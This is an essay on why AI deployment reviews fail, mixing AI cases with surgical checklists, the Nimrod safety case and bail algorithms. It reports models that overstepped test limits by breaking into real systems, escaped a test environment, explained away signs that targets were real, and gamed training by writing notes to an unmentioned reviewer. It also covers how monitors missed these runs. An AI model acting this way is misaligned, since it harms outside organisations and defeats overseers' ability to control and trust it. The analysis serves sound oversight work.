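In the third case, the tests caused the harm. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether it can break into computer systems, so that the company can design suitable safeguards. The model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

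Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth incident, which dated from January. The problem had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months.

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular objected to the tests, because nobody knew that the connection was open. But the transcripts contained signs that it was. In one incident, the model concluded that its target was real and stopped, while in another it recognised in all four runs that the system was real but continued. A person or program watching live could have ended these runs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests this way, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It began a large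 search in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment.

Reading a random sample of runs would probably have missed the problem. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into real systems. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Checking the connection would have been much easier. Before the test starts, someone tries to open an outside website from inside the test environment, and if the page loads, the test doesn't go ahead. The check is quick, and everyone already agreed on what the result should be. A fixed criterion works well for this kind of known condition. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its testing partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

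The old instructions made a false claim about the test environment, "You have no internet access", which people could easily mistake for a safety measure. Anthropic now tells partners to give the model an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", and to check separately that the environment is sealed.

However, the connection check would not have prevented every such incident. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so their environment could have passed the check earlier that day. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Those testers needed clear limits on what the model could do and a way to stop it.

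The check also wouldn't have revealed anything about the models' behaviour. Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish the task. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Sealing the connection would have protected the outside organisations, but Anthropic might then have released its models without knowing about this fault.

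Anthropic relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts in its search for past incidents, but the agents missed a group that included the fourth incident. The company discovered this while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

An automatic check also doesn't help if people ignore its warnings. Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training exercises, including some that a model could complete by cheating. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and those exercises stayed in use longer than they should have.

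### Did rules fail, or judgment?

Human judgment failed in both OpenAI's launch of HH and Meta's standards, so neither case can be blamed simply on numbers or written rules. No rule required OpenAI to launch HH. Its leaders considered the test results and the testers' unease, and wrongly decided to launch it. Meta's staff used their judgment to approve a bad rule. At Anthropic, the relevant rule would have worked, but no one had written it.

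The cases also suggest different remedies. OpenAI needed a test for sycophancy and Anthropic needed a test of the connection, so another fixed criterion could have helped each of them. Meta already had 200 pages of criteria and needed someone who would ask what would happen if a chatbot followed them, and who had the power to change them.

All these remedies look more obvious in hindsight than they were. A chatbot can misbehave in hundreds of ways, and a company that tested for each one might never release anything. But this excuse is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic than for most companies, because both had already thought of the condition that mattered. OpenAI had told its models not to be sycophantic, and Anthropic's instructions depended on the connection being closed. The experiments on finding unlisted hazards are therefore less relevant to these two failures than they might seem.

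### The launches nobody hears about

All three cases became public because something went wrong. That makes it very hard to tell how much a tester's unease is worth.

Suppose that ten testers try each of 1,000 updates, of which 20 are harmful. Each tester feels uneasy about a random 10% of the updates, so these feelings contain no information at all. On average, the results would look like this:

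| | At least one tester felt uneasy | Nobody felt uneasy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| **Harmless** | 638 | 342 | 980 |

Journalists who investigated the 20 harmful updates would find that someone had worried about 13 of them, and could truthfully report 13 ignored warnings. But a company that blocked every update someone worried about would block 651, and only 2% of those would be harmful, the same share as among all updates.

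Excellent testers might also worry about 13 of the 20 harmful updates, but about only 30 of the harmless ones. The 13 stories would be the same, so telling the two groups of testers apart would require knowing how often each worried about harmless updates, and companies have little reason to publish that.

The concern about HH was probably more than random unease, because it came from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose description of the fault closely matched users' later complaints. But the same team may have disliked earlier updates that caused no trouble.

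Hazards that reviews quietly stop are also missing from the record. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview. The company had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one, and saw this as a sign that the model was learning to game its training. The case shows that a company can act on odd behaviour before it harms anyone, although the decision was not about a launch. Anthropic disclosed it only in August, in a post prompted by the company's failures. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) is about another product that the public never got. If Meta held it back because of those tests, its review worked, and that success should count alongside the failure of its content standards.

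Written rules also leave more evidence than discussions do. Reuters could report on Meta's rule because someone had written it down. If a team had instead talked it over and decided that romantic chatbots were probably fine for teenagers, the harm could have been the same, but there might have been no document to leak. Public failures may therefore make written rules look worse than they are, because bad discussions are harder to find.

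## How does a review become a rubber stamp?

A review usually becomes a rubber stamp gradually, while the forms, meetings and approvals carry on as before. Staff fill in the paperwork without doing the checks it stands for, or write it to support a decision that someone has already made. Reviewers tend to favour whoever hired them, and managers find it safer to follow a recommendation than to question it. As launches become more frequent, people have less time to look at each one. These causes weaken both open-ended questions and fixed criteria, though some affect one more than the other.

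### Ticking the box without doing the check

Surgical checklists are useful for studying this problem because hospitals record patient deaths. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the operating team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, any allergies and the sponge count.

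Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues studied what happened when all of Ontario adopted such checklists and the provincial government began publishing how often each hospital used them (*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, 2014).

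| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | 101 Ontario hospitals (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 3,733 before, 3,955 after | 109,341 before, 106,370 after |
| **Deaths** | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| **Complications** | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| **Evidence of use** | Staff took all six measured safety steps for 34.2% of patients before and 56.7% after | Hospitals reported using the list in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |

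Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals but by less than a tenth in Ontario, where the drop could be due to chance.

In the last row, the 56.7% measures how often staff carried out all six steps, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the first cut, while the 98% measures how often someone at the hospital, often a nurse, counted the list as completed. A team that mumbled through all 19 items while the surgeon was still scrubbing could count towards the 98%. Even in the study where deaths nearly halved, staff missed at least one of the six steps for more than four in ten patients.

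Urbach and colleagues suggest that Ontario's hospitals may not have used the checklist properly. They cite a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory, where staff then fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell by 77% for patients whose teams completed the whole list, but not for those whose teams completed only part of it. Some of that difference must come from the patients' condition, because a team trying to save someone who is bleeding badly may skip the list, and that person is more likely to die anyway.

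Ontario's results may have explanations other than poor use. Staff in the earlier study's eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching them, and people often work more carefully under observation. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, since 61% of them had day surgery. In the earlier study's four richer hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be chance. Of the 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 ran some kind of training or special programme, so they did more than hand out a form.

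The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from a 20% drop in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they don't show that the list was useless. If the small drop in deaths was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would be well worth the effort. The clearer lesson is that a completion rate is poor evidence that a review works, since hospitals can report 98% completion while deaths and complications hardly change.

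Something similar happens with the risk tools that psychologists use for patients and offenders. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018), in *Do Risk Assessment Tools Help to Manage and Reduce Risk of Violence*, reviewed 73 studies and found that after professionals filled in a tool, they didn't consistently follow it or apply it to their plans. They did moderately well at giving riskier people more supervision or treatment, but didn't address many of the problems they had recorded. For example, a nurse might mark a man's drinking as highly relevant to his violence and then discharge him with no help to stop drinking.

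Viljoen and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that the tools directly reduce violence. The tools were more useful when agencies introduced them carefully, trained their staff and gave guidance on what to do with the results. A tool's value therefore depends only partly on its accuracy, which is what most prediction research measures.

Fixed lists are especially easy to complete without doing the checks. Suppose the companion chatbot's reviewers have to confirm that they checked what the chatbot reveals to a second person on a shared tablet. A reviewer who spends twenty minutes testing this and one who never opens the app can tick the same box. An open question requires a written answer, and a reader may notice if it lacks substance. But a reviewer can paste in last month's thoughtful answer in a few seconds.

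### Making the case for a decision already made

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The British government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The plane had a safety case, a document that uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for its intended use. BAE Systems, which manufactured the plane, and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced it in the years before the crash. The danger came from a very hot pipe close to places where fuel could collect. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified this danger and prevented the crash.

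He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to search for dangers, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and didn't make the extent of this clear to its customer when it handed over the work. QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, supported the work without reading the reports properly.

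Thirty years of flying is weak evidence about a rare fire, much as 12 harmless model releases are weak evidence about the thirteenth. The assumption was still understandable, because those years were some evidence of safety and would have reassured most people. A crash prompted the inquiry, so it can't show how many other safety cases had found dangers in time.

Haddon-Cave's wider criticism was that people write safety cases to show that something is safe when they should be looking for ways it isn't. He wanted safety cases to be shorter and to involve the people who operate the equipment, and he proposed calling them "risk cases". A new name won't do much by itself, but what the team is asked to do matters. If a manager asks the chatbot team to "document why this update is safe", the team will probably find reasons, whereas asking for the three most likely ways it could hurt someone, and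 the evidence against each, makes the team look for dangers.

This kind of decay harms open-ended reviews most, since a good writer can write a long argument for either conclusion. Even a crude fixed criterion, such as "do not accept the safety case while any hazard is unclassified", would have stopped the Nimrod handover. However, someone could have satisfied it in an afternoon by classifying every remaining hazard as "improbable". AI companies that rely on safety cases have the same weakness, particularly if the staff who write the case already know the launch date.

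### Leaning towards whoever is paying

Reviewers can also be sincere, careful and still biased. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their files. The researchers led a random selection of them to believe they were working for the prosecution and the rest to believe they were working for the defence, so the experts' existing views can't explain the bias.

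The experts scored each offender on two tools. The PCL-R, which measures psychopathy, requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99R mostly requires facts, such as the offender's age and number of earlier convictions. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores. The gap between the two sides reached 0.85 standard deviations on the PCL-R and was at most about half as large on the Static-99R.

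If we pick one expert from each side at random, the prosecution's expert would give the higher score half the time without any bias, about 73% of the time with a gap of 0.85 standard deviations, and about 62% of the time with a gap half as large.

So a more factual tool reduced bias but didn't eliminate it. Both tools are fixed lists, and the experiment didn't test an open question such as "How dangerous is this man?" The answers to such a question would probably have leaned at least as much, because the experts could also have chosen what to consider. The effect didn't appear in every expert or every case. On the other hand, real lawyers can pick experts whose opinions they already like, which the experiment ruled out.

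An internal deployment review usually has only one side, unlike a court case, where each side can hire an expert and the judge at least sees that the experts disagree. The company pays the reviewers, decides who gets promoted and may have told everyone that the launch matters. If these pressures bias all the reviewers toward approval, adding another won't help, and their agreement will look like strong evidence.

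Outside testers may feel some of this too, because they need the company to give them access again. But they can still change what a company releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing OpenAI's model for its potential for biological misuse. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

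That happened between late October and the launch on November 17, so a review can be quick without being a rubber stamp. But the change was fairly easy for OpenAI to accept. Versions with the full production safeguards had already been refusing the requests, so the fix strengthened a second layer of protection and didn't require the company to cancel anything.

### Following a recommendation for cover

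A manager who approves a launch that later hurts people will have to explain the decision. That is much easier if a test, a tool or a committee recommended the launch. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found evidence of a similar effect on judges.

Judges in Kentucky decide whether a defendant must put up money to get out of jail before trial. They already had access to an algorithm's estimate of each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants with low or moderate risk. The formula stayed the same, so a judge who had been reading the estimates learned nothing new about any defendant.

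After the new policy required judges to look at the algorithm's risk scores, lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%. Some of that rise may have come from judges who had previously ignored the scores. Albright separated this effect from the effect of the recommendation by estimating that judges had already been using the scores in about 80% of cases. For defendants near the line between moderate and high risk, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, which suggests that judges did not use the algorithm only for information.

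Another check supports the same conclusion. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced only minor charges and had no risk factors, even though any judge could see without a score that they were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to the judge, because whoever designed it would share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since nobody measured what the judges were afraid of. The judges might also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or found it less tiring to agree.

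People may follow a recommendation even when it is wrong. Albright cites earlier research on sentencing guidelines in which officials' arithmetic mistakes made some recommended sentences too high or too low. The mistakes still affected the sentences judges gave.

The effect varies in strength across settings. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomly gave or withheld a recommendation in 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge didn't see it and 75% when the judge did. The judge still disagreed with a quarter of the recommendations shown, which is hardly rubber-stamping. Seeing the recommendations didn't make the decisions noticeably more accurate.

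The contrast with Kentucky may be partly because the Wisconsin judge was already lenient. When the tool recommended release without cash bail, the judge agreed 85% of the time without seeing its advice. That left little room for the advice to increase agreement, which rose to 89% when the judge saw it. When the tool recommended cash bail, agreement rose from 43% to 52%.

Following a recommendation is often sensible, since people who override a good rule usually make its predictions worse. It becomes a problem when the recommendation covers less than the decision. A chatbot can pass every test on dangerous weapons and flattery and still tell a husband that his wife is looking for a flat. A manager who sees that all the tests passed has an excuse not to ask about that kind of disclosure.

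Fixed criteria protect reviewers from blame most directly, because a pass looks objective. Open discussion can protect them too, if enough people sign. When several departments approve a document, as Meta's did with its chatbot standards, each can say the others were also responsible.

A company could also use the effect deliberately, because it should work in both directions. A junior reviewer may not dare to delay a popular product on a hunch, but is much more comfortable saying that the product failed a test and the rule is to wait.

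### Too many reviews, too little time

Meta's reviewers once had to approve a new feature before it could reach the company's billions of users, but in 2025 the company began to change this. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) draws on internal documents that describe a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's risk assessments. Product teams fill in a questionnaire about their project and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has done so.

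People still review some projects, for example if a project involves new risks or the team asks for more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether a project gets it. The change in default may matter more than the speed, because a feature that nobody has reviewed can now launch, whereas before it had to wait.

Meta says in its defence that it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for new and complex issues, and audits the automated decisions. This argument has some force, because a reviewer who has to approve hundreds of changes in button colour isn't protecting anyone and will probably be less alert when something dangerous arrives. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years at Facebook, told Allyn and Bond that automation could cut duplicated work, though she thought people still needed to check the systems.

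The documents suggest a broad definition of "low-risk", however. Meta was considering automated reviews for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. The teams that describe their projects on the form therefore have the strongest reason to call them routine. Krieger said that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

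That could go wrong even if the sorting is good. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 updates are harmful, and that the questionnaire sends 100 updates to human reviewers, including 15 of the harmful ones. The other 900 are safer than average, as the company would claim, but five of them are harmful and no person has looked at them. If auditors then examine a random 5% of the 900, there is only about a 23% chance that they will find any of the five, so the company should expect the audit to find nothing wrong whether or not there is a problem.

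Meta went ahead with automated reviews and, according to Business Insider, cut jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025, telling staff that automated controls had reduced the need for them. Meta doesn't appear to have published what its audits found, so outsiders can't tell whether the automated reviews miss more than the human ones did. Even matching the human reviews wouldn't show much, since people approved Meta's chatbot standards.

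As launches increase, reviewers cut back on open questions first, because these take the most time. A team that gets twice as many launches and no extra staff will have shorter discussions or none. Fixed criteria are easier to keep applying, at least if a machine can run the tests. But somebody has to keep the criteria up to date, and that job is easy to postpone when another launch is always waiting.

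### Would an AI reviewer do better?

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and it can read every submission in full. It also tends to give similar answers to similar cases. In the pilot study *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment* (2025), language models and human experts rated invented cases using the HCR-20, a list of 20 factors for predicting violence. The models agreed with each other more than the experts did, and they gave higher risk ratings. The models concentrated on the offender's history, while the experts gave more attention to recent improvement.

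Consistency helps reviewers for the same reasons it helps formulas, but a reviewer can be consistently wrong. The offenders were invented, so nobody could check whose ratings were better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues made a partial check with real defendants. They gave Llama 3, a 2024 language model, 12 facts about each person in the Wisconsin trial and asked whether to require cash bail. Replacing the judge with the model would have made the decisions less accurate. The model would have required bail from substantially more people who would have caused no trouble, and the number of dangerous people it missed wasn't clearly different from the judge's.

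This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The judge also had information from the hearing, while the model had only the 12 facts. A harsh reviewer is the opposite of a rubber stamp, at least at first, but if it flags hundreds of harmless updates, people will get into the habit of dismissing its flags.

AI reviewers can also miss nearly all the risks they are meant to catch. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small test in which a model judged whether 54 AI outputs posed a safety risk. The author had marked 11 of the outputs as risky, and the model didn't match the author's label on any of them. Its labels still matched the author's on 72% of all the outputs, but a judge that wrote "no risk" every time would have matched 80%.

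The test was limited because one person wrote the items and labelled the answers, and the judge marked some of its own outputs. But the judge was also given a description of the correct behaviour for each item, which should have made marking easier. In a follow-up, three judge models all filled in every form in the required format, so a dashboard that counted completed reviews would have shown 100%.

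Deployment review also involves questions on which experts disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested AI models on one such question by asking them to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart.

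The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could easily be off by ten percentage points. Baig and colleagues couldn't distinguish any model except Fable 5 from guessing, even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

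The human figure of 77% somewhat overstates how well people do. It comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because people felt sure about them, and the researchers' agreement before the discussions was only 53%. The models may also have had too little chance to work through the proposals. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions.

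In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) doubt that AI is suited to this work. They argue that it can't identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns from its training. This is probably too strong, since developers already have tools that use language models to suggest whom a system could harm, and a model might well identify a shared tablet as a risk. It may still be bad at judging how much that risk matters compared with forty others, which is closer to what *TASTE* measures.

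Their stronger argument is that an AI reviewer trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve whatever Meta used to approve. If a company's old board wrongly cleared 15 harmful updates, and engineers scored the new AI reviewer by how often it agreed with the board, the reviewer would lose marks for catching any of the 15. It would reproduce the board's drift faster, and its high rate of agreement would look like proof of quality. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji don't show that Meta built its system this way. A company with records of what happened to users after each launch could avoid the problem by training the reviewer on those instead.

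An AI reviewer would probably make the problem of cover worse. Its verdict is the kind of recommendation that influenced Kentucky's judges, and it arrives before any person has formed an opinion. Although the AI has no salary to protect, it can still favour the company without anyone intending it, because the company chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides how cautious it should be.

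Product teams could also learn to get around the review. A human reviewer who has refused an update will remember it when the team resubmits it with a rosier description, but an AI system that starts afresh each time won't unless someone gives it the earlier submissions. If the system has a one in ten chance of wrongly approving a harmful update, and each reworded questionnaire is an independent try, a team that submits five versions has about a 41% chance of getting the update approved.

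## How can a review combine questions with rules, and be tested?

A review can use open questions to find hazards, fixed criteria to stop the clearest dangers, and structured judgment to decide about the rest. There is some evidence for each part, mostly from outside AI, but very little for the combination, so a company that adopts the combination should test it. The most direct test is to submit updates with known hazards and count how many the reviewers catch.

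### Holding back the verdict

In 2019 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony, proposed a procedure for big business decisions, such as whether to buy a competitor. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* gives its three main rules:

1. The decision makers choose a handful of key factors in advance.
2. People rate each factor separately, from the facts, without influencing one another.
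3. Nobody discusses the overall decision until every factor has a rating.

The last rule exists because people form an impression within minutes and then fit later facts to it. A director who already likes the deal may treat a worrying debt as a minor detail. That is harder if the directors must rate the debt before anyone praises the deal.

Kahneman and colleagues allow one exception, which is that the discussion can end if someone uncovers a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud. They also advise rating make-or-break factors first. They don't want fixed weights for the factors, because executives reject them and because factors can interact, as a chatbot's warm tone and long memory might. But in the forensic studies, on average, the final judgment only matched the sum of the ratings, so the freedom to weigh each case may help less than executives expect.

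The idea goes back to 1956, when Kahneman was serving in the Israeli Army. Interviewers' general impressions predicted recruits' success poorly, so he had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted success better than the general impressions. An intuitive rating was also useful if the interviewer made it after scoring the traits, and combining that rating with the average predicted success best.

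There is little evidence for the procedure as a whole. The main example is an unnamed venture capital firm whose members said the procedure saved time and led to several better investments. Measuring its effect would take years, and people who have just changed how they work may not be the best judges of whether the change helped.

### What job interviews show

Job interviews provide much more data. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall view. In a structured one, the interviewer rates set traits on set scales. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the average correlation with later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. The standard estimates from 1998 were 0.51 and 0.38. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers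 had often overcorrected for the fact that employers see only the performance of people they hired.

Suppose an employer interviews two applicants chosen at random. With those correlations, the applicant who interviews better would turn out to be the better worker about 64% of the time if the interview is structured and 56% if it isn't. An employer who relied on the structured interview would still pick the worse worker about 36% of the time.

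The results also varied a lot between workplaces. In about one in ten, structured interviews had a correlation below 0.18, which is slightly worse than the average for unstructured interviews. Because structured interviews differ from unstructured ones in several ways, these figures can't show how much of the benefit comes from delaying the verdict.

Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes tested separate ratings more directly in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (2006). The US National Institutes of Health had refused to use separate ratings for research proposals because nobody had compared the methods on scientific material. So the researchers had people at scientific conventions rate talks, either with one overall score or with separate scores on five criteria. Separate ratings produced better agreement between raters in four of six sessions,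 and three of those differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment, with posters, the advantage was small enough to be due to chance. Better agreement doesn't show that the ratings were more accurate, and nobody had a true score for each talk to compare them with.

A company should expect some resistance to separate ratings. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), participants rated colleges and job applicants, and preferred giving overall ratings even though these did worse statistically. The researchers considered whether people like overall ratings because they leave room for appealing factors that shouldn't count. A reviewer who is friends with the product team might prefer overall ratings for the same reason.

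### A checklist that can pause a project

The University of Rochester Medical Center's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* combines questions with rules. Teams that develop or deploy AI for patient care, teaching or research answer 27 questions with "yes", "no" or "unclear". Ten questions are starred, including whether patients know they are dealing with an AI. A "no" to any starred question means an immediate pause and an ethics consultation. If a team answers "no" or "unclear" to more than two questions in any of the five sections, the centre recommends that it pause and ask for advice.

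This arrangement is sensible because only a few answers force a pause, and doubts about the rest lead to a conversation. The centre also describes the checklist as an early screen, not a full ethics review.

But some of the rules work backwards. One starred question asks whether the AI uses demographic features, such as race or religion, to make predictions. If the rule is read literally, a tool that ignores race has to pause because the answer is "no", while a tool that uses race can proceed. The previous version, *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025), had the same fault, which remained after the centre reworded that section in April 2026.

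In another section, "no" is the reassuring answer to three questions, such as whether the tool targets vulnerable people. A harmless room-booking tool would therefore get three noes and a recommended pause. The starred questions also have a gap, because "unclear" doesn't force a pause. A team that hasn't worked out who is accountable for its tool could tick "unclear" and continue.

These faults probably do little damage while people use the checklist to start a discussion, because anyone can see what the writers meant. They would matter more if software applied the rules. The centre could have found them by filling in the form for one obviously safe tool and one obviously dangerous one, which would take about ten minutes.

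### The companion chatbot's review

With the update, the companion chatbot remembers earlier conversations and writes more warmly. Suppose four reviewers, Asha, Ben, Carla and Tomas, have two weeks to review the update. All the numbers about this launch are invented.

Testers start with three checks, any of which can stop the launch:

- The chatbot must not urge the user to stay in more than 10 of 500 scripted goodbyes.
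- It must not ignore a user who describes a suicide plan in any of 200 long conversations.
- It must never mention anything that the user has deleted from its memory.

The update passes the second and third checks but fails the first, with 14 pushy replies, so the product team has to fix it.

The suicide check resembles the test in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which used 960 conversations between chatbots and simulated users who were thinking about suicide or planning it. The test's scoring also has a fixed stop: a chatbot that misses even one message about a plan can't get the top mark for recognising risk, however well it does otherwise.

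A stop also has to be narrow enough for a decent product to pass. Even the two safest chatbots that Liao and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, showed behaviour scored as harmful in nearly half of their conversations. A rule against any harmful behaviour would have blocked everything they tested.

A review has good reason to check suicide separately instead of including it in an average, because a large improvement in the overall failure rate can hide a lack of progress on suicide risk. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. Telling the chatbots the user's age and instructing them to focus on safety cut the overall failure rate from 43% to 25%, and failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the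 time, the same as before.

While the product team works on the goodbyes, the reviewers look for hazards that nobody has listed. Each spends an afternoon alone with the chatbot. Three of them use directed scenario review:

- Asha looks for secrets that the chatbot might reveal to someone else in the same home. She finds that it asks the husband about his wife's flat-hunting.
- Ben plays a user who only hints at being in danger and refuses the first offer of help. The chatbot asks whether he is safe, but only after his second hint.
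- Carla asks what the product team would be proudest of if it cared only about daily use. She notices that when she refuses to ring her sister, the chatbot replies that it will always be there for her.
- Tomas has no assigned subject. He finds that the chatbot remembers his jokes as facts.

Ben's instructions draw on Mock and colleagues, who found that chatbots often did worse when the teenager resisted. Without the safety instructions, failures to keep to safe limits on diagnosis, medication and drug use rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a limit the chatbot had set.

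The reviewers hand in their findings in writing before they meet, so that the meeting can't lose any. Then they read one another's findings and privately rate four factors, from 0 for no plausible harm to 4 for likely and severe harm:

| | Asha | Ben | Carla | Tomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy at home | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Response to a crisis | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| False memories | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

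The company wrote its combining rule before the review began. If at least two reviewers rate a factor at 3 or higher, the product team must change the design and the reviewers must rate that factor again. If two ratings of the same factor are more than one point apart, the reviewers explain their reasons to each other, and the original ratings stay on record.

Privacy meets both conditions. Ben and Tomas had assumed everyone has their own login, while Asha had looked it up and found that 6% of accounts have more than one regular user. Ben now agrees with her. The average of all 16 ratings is only 1.7, so a rule based on that average could easily have let the problem through.

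The product team changes the chatbot so that it mentions earlier conversations only after the user enters a code. Asha tries again and can't get it to reveal anything about the flat. The reviewers now rate privacy at 1 or 2. Pushy replies are down to 6 in 500 in a test that uses new scripts, in case the developers had fixed the problem only for the old ones.

Each reviewer writes down a verdict before the group discusses, for the first time, whether to release the update. The rules allow release, but Carla, who chairs the review, is still uneasy because none of the four factors covers how a warmer tone and a better memory might together affect a lonely person over months. She limits the launch to 5% of adult users for the first month.

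Carla can do that on her own authority because it adds caution. If she wanted to release the update despite a failed check or two high ratings, she would need written approval from a senior executive who doesn't run the product. The company records both kinds of override and what happened afterwards.

### The same update with only questions, or only rules

With only the three checks, the update would have gone back to the developers once, returned with 6 pushy replies and launched to everyone. The husband would have heard about the flat, because no check involved a second person.

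With only the open search, the reviewers would have found the problem with the shared tablet. But no rule written in advance would have required them to fix it, so the decision might have depended on who argued best. They might also have missed the pushy goodbyes. The chatbot produced these 2.8% of the time, so if the reviewers had said goodbye 20 times in total, they would have had a 57% chance of seeing none. Even if they had seen one, they couldn't have told whether the rate was one in 20 or one in 500.

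This example favors the combined review because the update has one fault of each kind. If the update had neither, the combined review would have taken longer than a simpler one and reached the same verdict.

### Which steps rest on evidence?

| Step | Evidence for it | What the company still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stops | Consistent rules usually predict at least as well as unaided experts. | The three checks and the limit of 10 in 500 |
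| Assigned scenarios | They helped in several software experiments, but not in all. | The scenarios, and whether to leave one reviewer free |
| Separate, private ratings | Structured interviews predict better, and separate ratings can improve agreement. | The four factors and the scale |
| Two high ratings force a change | Simple combining rules often work well. | Why two ratings, and why 3 or higher |
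| Verdict at the end | Kahneman's interviews with recruits support it. | Who chairs the review |
| Overrides that add caution | There is no good evidence that they improve predictions. | How many false alarms to accept |

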